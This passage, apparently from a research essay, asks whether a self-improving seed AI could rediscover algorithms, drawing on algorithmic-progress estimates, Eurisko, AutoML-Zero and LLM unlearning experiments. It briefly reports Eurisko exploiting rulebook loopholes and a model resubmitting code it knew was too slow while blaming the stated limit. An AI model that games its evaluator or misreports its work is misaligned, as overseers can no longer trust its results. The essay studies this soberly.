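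Extending these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better division of computation for 3.7, and the innovations that help equally at every scale for only 2.6. Ho's total is about 6.5 times larger. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

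These figures are shaky because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also do better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers.

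If the results are roughly right, a seed that runs small tests has less to gain from recovering modern algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the period may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A seed could also reject a good algorithm because it tested it on too small a model. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would look better. That crossing is far outside the measured range. A modern chip does 10¹³ FLOP in a fortieth of a second, so a seed with such a chip could still discover the Transformer's advantage. A seed would be most likely to miss the better division of computation in tests of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where it brings almost no benefit, although by the same formula much smaller tests would show a clear gain.

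This also explains why Barnett and Gundlach reach different conclusions about limits on computation. Barnett argues that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since researchers made half of the innovations with so little computation. Gundlach and colleagues think such limits could slow it substantially. The first experiments on an idea can take little computation even if most of its value is realized and demonstrated later, at a much larger scale. How much these limits would hold back a software intelligence explosion depends on the growth model.

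### How fast efficiency improves each year

Ho's 22,000-fold gain amounts to about 2.8-fold a year, and Gundlach's 3,360-fold gain to about 2.1-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews a much wider range of estimates for pretraining, with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That guess also covers post-training, which most estimates leave out even though much recent progress has come from it.

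The estimates vary so widely because the data are poor. Most compare models that companies have already released, often without knowing how much computation went into them, and a benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. Some methods also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. The Epoch AI review acknowledges that its author used this assumption in earlier work, and that correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

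*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published by Patel and Han in September 2026, avoids some of these problems. They combined training recipes published between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made training 3.7 times as efficient, while moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made it 12 times as efficient. Both changes together made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, a gain of 1.57-fold a year.

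The table converts some of these rates into doubling times for software efficiency. Each doubling halves the computation needed for the same performance.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later training | 10-fold | under 4 months |

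A few well-known estimates agree more closely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, and a separate study found about 3-fold. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading, because some estimates concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. It attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

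A small seed with no access to human writing could not reproduce any of the gain from better data, however good its algorithms were. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its compilers used a trained classifier to pick out the most useful text. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality, so data may account for a smaller share of the gain at the frontier.

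The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who invent nothing and train the same kind of Transformer with more computation each year. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats such effects as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress. A measured gain of 3-fold a year therefore doesn't mean that researchers find enough new algorithms each year to cut the computation needed threefold.

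### Sorting, searching and other classical algorithms

Most algorithms that a seed would need are unrelated to language models. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council's evidence came from a single area, methods for solving systems of linear equations. Sherry and Thompson checked the claim against a much broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers.

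They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem exactly. Sorting by comparison, for example, is a family of 18 algorithms that includes bubble sort. An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced the rate at which the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. By this standard, the 113 original algorithms were followed by 163 improvements, an average of 1.44 per family. A family has about eight algorithms on average, so most published algorithms were not improvements on earlier ones by this measure.

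About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, generally because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. One example is the problem of arranging n items in a search tree to minimize lookup time, for which the obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose time grows with the cube of n. In the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes time proportional to n × log(n), and nobody has found a faster exact method since.

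The benefit also depends on the size of the problem:

| Number of items | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

As with language models, someone who works only on small problems benefits much less from better algorithms. These calculations ignore constant factors, which can matter a great deal. Some of the theoretically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. But they could count the steps in both the first and the latest algorithm for 65% of families, and including the constants hardly changed the results for those families.

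The first algorithm in a family is often the easiest for a seed to rediscover, since many are simple brute-force methods. In about half of the families, that algorithm would give the seed most of the performance available today. Those families are not necessarily easy, because some may have had an optimal algorithm from the start, while in others every attempt at improvement has failed. In the 14% of families with the largest gains, a seed that missed a later algorithm could be unable to solve even moderately large problems.

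In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families already known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have become optimal, the easy discoveries may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found smoother progress, with many small improvements that together were about 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how running time grows, so they left out the small improvements that can make progress look smooth.

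Barnett's method would estimate that most classical algorithms took almost no compute to invent, because their inventors worked them out by reasoning and needed few experiments. The effort went into thinking, and nobody recorded how long that took. If each of the 276 originals and improvements took ten years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of a large training run in 2026. If each took a hundred years, counting everyone who tried and failed, the total would be about one whole run. These estimates are for brains that had already learned mathematics from other people. A bare seed starts without that education, so it could need many orders of magnitude more compute.

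## Experiments that start from almost nothing

Researchers can also measure rediscovery directly by giving a program a few basic concepts or operations and seeing what it finds. The program always needs something to start with, so the results depend heavily on what people give it.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes two early programs of this kind. The first, AM (1976), started with elementary concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics changed a concept to make a new one, and others judged whether the result was interesting. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code, so it made new concepts by changing code.

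A small change of this kind can produce a real mathematical idea. Suppose a piece of code decides whether two lists are equal by comparing them element by element. If you delete only the comparison, the code tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. According to the journalist George Johnson, AM rediscovered arithmetic and some theorems in elementary number theory. It also produced many useless concepts, such as an operation that checks whether two things are equal and puts the true-or-false answer into a set.

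AM eventually stopped finding much. Lenat thought this was because the program could not produce powerful new heuristics for the new fields it reached. He therefore designed Eurisko to treat heuristics as concepts too, so that one heuristic could change another. If the new heuristics were better at producing heuristics, the process would be recursive self-improvement.

Eurisko started on mathematics with the same set theory as AM and 50 heuristics, into which Lenat and two colleagues had condensed most of AM's 243. It later worked on number theory too, using concepts that it had mostly discovered itself and Lenat had tidied up by hand. Starting with about 200 concepts from the two fields, Eurisko considered another thousand in some 500 hours of running and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics. One was that if a program will use an inverse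 function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had abstracted this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and finding all the ways to factor a number, which is slow. But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what is easy to find there.

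### A tournament win with a lot of help

Eurisko did better at Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. A ship has about 50 settings with about ten values each, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships, so there are as many as 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible fleets. Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program changed the designs, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided its next changes. One rule was to choose values just short of extreme.

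Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the US national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Much of Eurisko's success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then made no difference. Lenat didn't mind, since he wanted to win the tournament rather than learn about naval warfare. But a search finds whatever its evaluator rewards, and the evaluator here was a rulebook that modeled real battles poorly.

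Lenat also did much of the work himself. He wrote 146 concepts about the game by hand. During Eurisko's 1,300-hour run, he went through its results about every twelve hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

### Why the early programs ran out of steam

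Lenat came to think that AM had worked largely because of Lisp. The language has deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to a mathematical concept written in Lisp often gives another sensible mathematical concept. Lisp has no such ties to heuristics, and when he applied the same changes to heuristics written in it, the results were almost always useless and often worse than useless.

He solved this by designing a new language for heuristics. Each heuristic had dozens of separate entries for its conditions, actions and other properties, rather than one large lump of code, and changing one entry usually gave a meaningful variant. Accordingly, Lenat and Brown give representation a crucial role in forming theories in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a paper on AM and its successors, also took from Eurisko the lesson that a concept's form has to be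 closely tied to its meaning.

If they are right, much of what AM seemed to discover was already easy to reach in Lisp, much as the compare-and-swap instruction accounted for most of the success in the sorting example. This would be a problem for a small seed, which would need a suitable language for every new field it entered. Lenat designed Eurisko's language, though Eurisko could extend it a little. During the mathematical runs, it invented seven useful new types of entry, four of them only for heuristics.

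Lenat also found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because a heuristic can be judged only by the concepts it produces, and a test might need a dozen of them. Any seed that tries to improve its own search will have the same problem, because it has to run the new search for a while to see whether it is better.

Eurisko's most ambitious form of self-improvement was rewriting its own control code, which decides what to work on next. Lenat had stored this code in a form that the program could change, but the attempt failed completely because every rewrite led to bugs. He attributed the bugs to Eurisko's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

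Failures like these led to the phrase "bootstrap fallacy". Hall uses it for the view, common among AI researchers when he wrote in 2007, that it is a mistake to think a machine could improve itself without limit. Supporters of this view cite AM and Eurisko most often, which Hall finds ironic because those programs came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. He agrees that many learning machines hit a ceiling, but not that all possible ones must. In his view, Solomonoff's theory of prediction rules out a general proof of such a ceiling. The theory describes an ideal learner that finds any regularity in its data. No computer can run this learner, but nothing seems to prevent computers from approximating it ever more closely.

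Hall's reply is fair but doesn't help much in practice, since an approximation can keep improving and still take billions of years to become useful. The failures are weak evidence against self-improvement in general, because they come from a few programs on the computers of the time, and Lenat could say fairly precisely what each one lacked.

### How AutoML-Zero works

Decades later, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google started from much less. In *AutoML-Zero*, they searched for complete machine learning algorithms using little more than school mathematics. They wanted to know whether a search could find both a model and the method for training it.

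Each candidate program has three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once and puts starting values into memory. Predict reads an example, such as an image, and leaves its answer in a fixed place. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. To score a candidate, the evaluator runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then measures how well Predict alone does on new examples.

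The instructions come from a list of 65 operations on single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). Real and colleagues picked operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and matrix multiplication. They left out calculus and everything specific to machine learning. Most neural networks learn by following the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Without calculus operations, a program that learns this way has to build the gradient from simpler steps.

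The search imitates evolution and usually keeps a population of between 100 and 1,000 programs on each processor core. In each cycle it picks ten at random and copies the best of them. Nine times out of ten it also makes a random change to the copy. It may:

- insert or remove one instruction
- replace all the instructions in one of the three parts
- change one detail of an instruction, such as the place in memory that it reads

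The copy joins the population and the oldest program leaves, however good it is. A program can therefore last only through its descendants.

Because the test tasks are tiny, one core can test 2,000 to 10,000 candidate programs a second. The experiments generally ran for five days, so a thousand cores could test up to 4.3 × 10¹² programs.

### Random search and evolution compared

Real and colleagues first generated programs at random to see how rare good ones are. They began with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. To make random search feasible, they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each part. Even so, only about one program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written method. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient at finding such programs.

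Good programs can be as rare as 1 in 10¹², even for a trivial task. Random search on one core, testing 10,000 candidates a second, would take about three years to find one. Evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks became harder. Random search found no good programs once the data no longer followed a simple weighted sum.

Evolution did better because, unlike random search or Levin's universal search, it can build on programs that are only partly right.

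### Rediscovering backpropagation

The harder data came from "teachers", two-layer neural networks with random weights, so Real and colleagues knew that a good solution existed. When they scored candidates on data from a single teacher, evolution produced a program that contained the teacher's prediction formula, with the teacher's weights as constants. This program solved the test perfectly without learning anything.

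They then used up to 100 teachers with different weights, so no fixed set of constants would work. This time evolution produced a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts with the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much to change each weight.

The evolved Predict multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, replaces negative results with zero and takes a weighted sum of what remains. Learn then calculates the error and corrects both sets of weights. The program learns even though one of these corrections, the one for the second layer, is only approximate. The exact method multiplies the error by each output of the first layer, whereas the evolved program multiplies it by 1 if that output is positive and by 0 if not.

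This experiment's starting point included some human choices. The programs began with random instructions rather than empty, and their lengths were fixed. People had also chosen the operations that evolution could combine, allowing only those that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. There were three for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn.

The search was still hard, because with three instructions in Predict, nine in Learn and fourteen places in memory, there are about 5 × 10³⁷ ways to fill those two parts. A thousand cores could have tried at most one in 10²⁵ of them in five days. Many of these programs do the same thing, since it doesn't matter which place in memory holds which value, so there was more than one correct solution. But the search could hardly have found one without building on partial successes.

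### Starting from empty programs

For their main experiment, Real and colleagues used 10,000 cores, allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and started with empty programs. The programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. To speed up testing, the researchers reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. For variety, half of the cores used images of handwritten digits instead.

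In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat an ordinary two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tuned the best program's constants and tested it on the full-size images. It classified 84.06% of them correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The researchers tuned each of these two methods with as much total computation as they had spent finding and tuning the evolved program.

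The winning algorithm multiplies two noisy versions of the input together through a matrix of weights, rather than using a two-layer network. During training, it scales every gradient to the same length. For its final predictions, it uses the sum of the weights from all the training steps, which in this task gives the same answers as their average. Researchers already knew all of these techniques, so the search had rediscovered them. Summing the weights mattered most, and removing that step reduced accuracy by about four percentage points.

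Real and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they varied the number of cores and the search method. The searches again started from empty programs, but could use only the operations needed for a neural network. The table shows how many runs beat an ordinary two-layer network on new tasks.

| Cores | Basic evolution | With four improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
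| 100 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The four improvements were exchanging programs between cores, skipping programs that behave like earlier ones, adding the handwritten digits, and ending tests of weak candidates early. Without them, even a thousand cores were not enough. People devised all four, and a bare seed would have to find them too.

Adapting an existing algorithm took less computation. Real and colleagues used a thousand cores for some searches that started with the evolved neural network instead of empty programs. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs produced algorithms that made smaller and smaller corrections as training went on, a well-known technique, compared with only 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced algorithms that added noise inside the network, which helps to prevent memorising.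 None did with 800 examples.

### What people still supplied

AutoML-Zero began with far less than Eurisko, but even the empty programs were only part of the seed:

- The three-part frame separated prediction from learning, ran them in the right order and kept the memory between examples.
- The list of operations suited neural networks well. Multiplying a matrix by a vector does most of the work of a layer in a single instruction. Another instruction gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest, which is exactly the gradient of replacing negative numbers with zero.
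- Real and colleagues provided labelled images, turned them into small tasks and decided how to score a candidate.
- They also wrote the evolutionary search and interpreted its results, which included cleaning up the code and tuning the constants.

They acknowledge that some human bias remains in the choice of programs that the search can express.

AutoML-Zero's search procedure never changed, because the programs it evolved classify images and cannot design better searches. Real and colleagues deliberately dropped Lenat and Schmidhuber's goal of self-modification. Their result is therefore good evidence that a search can rediscover a learning algorithm from simple operations, but almost no evidence about whether a seed could speed up its own search. Lenat's Eurisko was designed to improve its own search and started with much more built in, but it made little progress.

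### How small tests mislead a search

AutoML-Zero used small tasks to make its search feasible, but some of the evolved programs depended on the tasks being small. A learning algorithm must set the size of the correction it makes after each example. Some programs set it to the length of a certain vector, which happened to be about right for the small images. On larger images the vector had a different length, and accuracy could fall dramatically. Real and colleagues had to find such lines of code by hand and replace them with constants they could tune. An isolated seed would have to find and fix these accidental dependencies by itself, and small tests would not reveal them.

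An earlier project, *Backprop Evolution* (Alber, Bello and colleagues, 2018), had a similar problem with short training runs. It searched for formulas that train neural networks better than backpropagation does. The search started with much more than AutoML-Zero's. The network was a modern image-recognition design, and the ingredients included the gradient that backpropagation computes and ready-made ways to rescale, limit or randomly drop values. A formula could combine these in up to three steps.

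The search tested each formula by training a network for 20 passes through the data. The best formula reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation. The discovered formulas also worked on a network with ten times as many parameters, where the best beat backpropagation by about 15 percentage points. But after 100 passes the lead shrank to 93.0% against 92.4%, and it disappeared when the networks used momentum, a common technique that carries part of each correction over to the next. Alber and colleagues suspected the short tests were the cause, so they repeated the search with 100 passes per test and a smaller network, but the results were much the same.

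Most of the best formulas were backpropagation with an adjustment. One that did well in every test divided the gradient by its overall size. AutoML-Zero later found nearly the same trick without being given the gradient. This suggests that rescaling the gradient is fairly easy to find by this kind of search. Neither project found a replacement for backpropagation that was clearly better once training had finished.

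### From a two-layer network to a modern system

One five-day AutoML-Zero run on 10,000 cores took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming each core did between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. The published experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Evolution therefore used 10% to 100% as much computation to find a small image classifier. The Transformer's inventors achieved far more with their computation because they already knew backpropagation and had good ideas about what to try.

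The number of tries needed to go further depends mainly on whether each new part is useful without the others. If a modern system needs ten more parts, each as rare as 1 in 10¹², finding them one at a time takes about 10¹³ tries, but finding them all at once takes 10¹²⁰. Nobody knows how many parts of a modern system can be built up from simple operations through steps that are each useful on their own.

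Testing also takes much more computation. At the speeds assumed above, AutoML-Zero used about 10⁵ to 10⁶ FLOP on each candidate. Gundlach and colleagues could measure the Transformer's advantage over older networks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A search that used 10¹⁵ FLOP on each of 4.3 × 10¹³ candidates, as many as AutoML-Zero could have tried in one run, would need about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 200 times the computation of a large training run in 2026, for a single innovation. Stopping weak candidates early saved about three quarters of the computation in AutoML-Zero. The same saving here would still leave the equivalent of about 50 large training runs.

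The programs in AutoML-Zero also can't express some important methods. They handle one example at a time, so they can't use batch normalisation, which adjusts values using a whole group of examples. They have no loops or reusable functions, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately, even if all the layers are the same. With functions, it could find one layer and reuse it, much as DreamCoder reuses entries in its library. But each new kind of instruction gives the search more programs to look through.

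Better search spaces can quickly reduce the compute a search needs. Real and colleagues point to architecture search, which looks for good arrangements of ready-made network layers. Within about two years, comparable experiments went from needing hundreds of GPUs to one, after people designed better search spaces. They expect similar work could greatly improve AutoML-Zero. That work would reduce the compute needed by putting more human knowledge into the seed. AlphaEvolve, a later system, goes much further in this direction by using trained language models to propose changes to programs.

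## Experiments that remove known algorithms and ask for them back

A trained language model can propose far better changes to a program than AutoML-Zero's random ones, but the text it learned from contains nearly every well-known algorithm. If a model writes Dijkstra's algorithm when asked for the shortest routes through a network, it has most likely remembered it, so its success is little evidence of how hard the algorithm would be to find. To measure rediscovery, researchers first have to remove the algorithm from what the model knows.

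### Why disguising the question is not enough

The easiest method is to change the names in a question so that the model doesn't recognise it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival scientific explanations and asked it which one in each pair was a reinterpretation of what people already knew. With the real names, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. With neutral names, it was right in 48%, and guessing would give 50%. The model still picked relativity every time, because a formula with the square root of 1 − v² is recognisable whatever letters it uses. Many algorithms would also be recognisable after their names were changed.

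Memory may not explain the whole drop. The model's accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five pairs that the researchers had constructed themselves. It presumably had no history of these pairs to remember, so meaningful names probably help a model reason as well as recall.

Another method is to test only on work published after the model's training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) compares AI agents on papers from before and after the cutoff, and the agents did worse on the later papers. But the cutoff is only an approximate guide to what a model was trained on, and the method doesn't work for classic algorithms, which are all older than any language model.

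### Training a model to forget one algorithm

The cleanest experiment would be to train a new model on text that never mentions the algorithm, but repeating this for every algorithm would cost too much. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* therefore uses unlearning. The researchers chose 20 algorithms and three small models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't, and Gemma-4-12B. For each algorithm, they made a separate version of each model with only that algorithm unlearned.

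Unlearning took two steps. The first trained the model to say it didn't know an algorithm, using about 3,000 examples for each one. To make these, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string and collected the original model's answer, which typically said it didn't recognize the name. They then put the real name back into both the question and the answer.

In the second step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and a larger model judged them. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Some questions named the algorithm and others only described the problem it solves. Each answer continued from an opening in which the model claimed to remember, so the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to start with a refusal. The model also trained on about 20,000 unrelated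 examples to protect its other abilities.

Afterwards, the researchers asked roughly 50 new questions about each algorithm. On average, 96%, 94% and 90% of the three models' answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm.

### Asking for the algorithm back

The model with the algorithm removed then received a programming problem that the algorithm solves. The prompt asked it to invent a method and limited how fast the running time could grow. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds to submit a program. A program passed if it gave correct outputs and ran about as fast as a reference version. When a program failed, a second copy of the same model, instructed not to reveal the solution, explained what was wrong.

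The model saw the problem alone, with a hint giving the general idea, or with a hint explaining the method step by step in ordinary language. The researchers ran 128 attempts at each level of help, spread over eight versions of the problem. They also read every program that passed the tests, because tests can miss errors. They did not count one program meant to find the item that fills more than half of a list, because it checked 64 items picked by a fixed formula and would fail on a list designed to defeat that formula.

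The table shows the average recovery rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, and in brackets how many of the 20 algorithms the model found at least once.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% (19) | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% (17) | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
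| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% (20) | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, no model found any of nine algorithms. The general hint added only a few percentage points. The step-by-step explanation brought success rates most of the way back to what they were before the algorithms were removed, and raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rate above its earlier level. The models could therefore still write the programs, but mostly lacked the idea behind them.

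### Dijkstra's algorithm and Strassen's

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others if no link has a negative length. It repeatedly takes the nearest point it hasn't processed and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to each of its neighbours. After unlearning the algorithm, the three models recovered it without hints in 55.5%, 8.6% and 88.3% of attempts.

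In one successful attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave up in the first round. In the second it submitted a program that treated every link as equally long, and in the third it used Bellman-Ford, an older and slower method that it still knew. In the fourth it noticed that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the remaining points for the nearest one "if we don't use a heap". A heap is the data structure that programmers usually use in Dijkstra's algorithm, so the model seems to have partly remembered the algorithm. The time limit was also a hint, because it matches the time needed to scan all the points once for each point.

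Gemma-4-12B succeeded in only 52.3% of attempts at this problem before unlearning, and it did better afterward. The usual heap-based version of the algorithm may not meet this task's limits, so a model that can reproduce it may have been more likely to submit a solution that fails.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices, each split into four blocks, using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this within each block makes the time for n-by-n matrices grow as about n^2.81 instead of n³. After unlearning, none of the models found the algorithm without hints or with the general hint to use fewer than eight multiplications. The two Qwen models had never solved this task before unlearning either, so their failures are not very informative. Gemma-4-12B had solved it in 60.9% of attempts before unlearning, and afterward it solved it in 88.3% when given the steps.

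Strassen's algorithm is hard to reach by gradual improvement. It uses seven products of sums and differences of matrix blocks. If each block may only be added, subtracted or left out, there are 1,600 possible products (ignoring reversed signs) and about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose seven. A choice with one wrong product usually saves nothing, so a searcher gets no sign of being close. A machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, with a thousand steps for each check, could check every choice in about an hour and a half. But to write that search, someone would already have to know what form the answer takes, which is much of the discovery.

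### Which algorithms came back

The models generally recovered the easier algorithms but not the harder ones. Luogu, a Chinese website for programming practice, rates problems on eight levels. Eleven of the 12 algorithms with problems on levels 2 and 3 were recovered by at least one model without hints. No model recovered any of the six on levels 4 to 7 or the two that have no rating.

The one easy algorithm that no model recovered was the Boyer-Moore majority vote, the intended solution to the half-of-a-list problem. It keeps one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and when it reaches zero the next item becomes the candidate. An item that fills more than half of the list always ends up as the candidate. The program takes only a few lines, so a universal search, which tries short programs first, would find it fairly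 early. Its shortness didn't help a model that reasons from familiar methods, because the trick resembles nothing else the model would normally try.

### What more attempts would add

Feedback on failed programs made Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often, but the model recovered ten algorithms with or without it. The success rate was 20.5% without feedback, 30.1% when a copy of the model explained the errors, and 36.6% when a much stronger model did. Without feedback, the model's reasoning grew shorter from round to round, and in one attempt it resubmitted a program that its reasoning had identified as too slow and attributed the problem to the stated limit.

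When a model recovered an algorithm, it usually did so within the first two to five rounds. The researchers suggest that a model's initial direction largely determines the outcome, so starting over may uncover more than further revisions.

A model that fails to find an algorithm in 128 attempts may still be able to find it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has an 88% chance of failing all 128. So the experiment doesn't show whether the model can't find the nine missing algorithms or finds them only rarely. One success in a thousand attempts would be enough for a self-improving system with a reliable test. A model with four billion parameters uses about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token it writes, so even a long attempt takes only around 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand attempts would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a quarter of the computation in the Transformer's published experiments.

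### Blocking only the name

The researchers also tried a milder intervention that leaves the model's knowledge in place. As the model wrote, they blocked the tokens that begin the names of the algorithm and related algorithms. They could do this with larger models too, though with only 32 attempts per algorithm.

| Model | Average recovery rate | With names blocked | Strassen's algorithm, names blocked | Pollard's rho, names blocked |
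|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 43.8% | 62.5% |

Pollard's rho finds factors of large numbers. On average the rate fell by 23 percentage points, which suggests that models often rely on an algorithm's name to recall it. In one attempt at splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight, Qwen3-4B-Thinking named the Stoer-Wagner algorithm and wrote it correctly when the name was allowed. With the name blocked, it submitted a simpler program that solves a different problem.

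Part of the 23-point fall comes from side effects of removing the algorithms. The blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm included single letters such as D, F and K, which a programmer might want for other purposes. Scores on general tests also fell, by 3.7 points in programming and 6.0 in mathematics, though these falls are much smaller than 23 points.

### Whether the test is too easy or too hard

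The unlearning experiment was easier than real invention in several ways. The models retained some knowledge of the removed algorithms, most of all Dijkstra's, which they still revealed in 18% to 28% of their answers to the test questions. They also kept all the other algorithms, including close relatives. Each task also stated how efficient the answer had to be. Anyone who understands a limit of n to the power log₂ 7 can infer that seven multiplications are enough, a hint Strassen did not have.

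On the other hand, unlearning may have damaged the ability to rediscover. In a failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking produced the right idea, handling points in order of their current distance, but rejected it as belonging to Prim's algorithm. During unlearning, the judge had given no reward to any answer that said a priority queue (the kind of structure that gives this order) could solve shortest-path problems. This trained the model to avoid part of the solution, a bias that a person who had never heard of the algorithm would not have.

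The results for Prim's algorithm itself look suspicious for the same reason. Prim's algorithm connects all the points of a network with the least total length, and differs from Dijkstra's mainly in the distance it compares. The three model versions with Prim's algorithm removed still retained Dijkstra's, yet two never recovered Prim's, and the third, Gemma-4-12B, recovered it in only 3.1% of attempts.

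Unlearning also did some general damage. Averaged over the 20 versions, Gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and in the version that had unlearned how to undo the Burrows-Wheeler transform (a rearrangement of text used in compression) it fell to 45.6%. The researchers respond that step-by-step hints restored most of the performance. This shows that the models could still follow instructions and write code, but inventing a method takes more than those abilities. The researchers also ran unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so nobody knows how much the results would vary.

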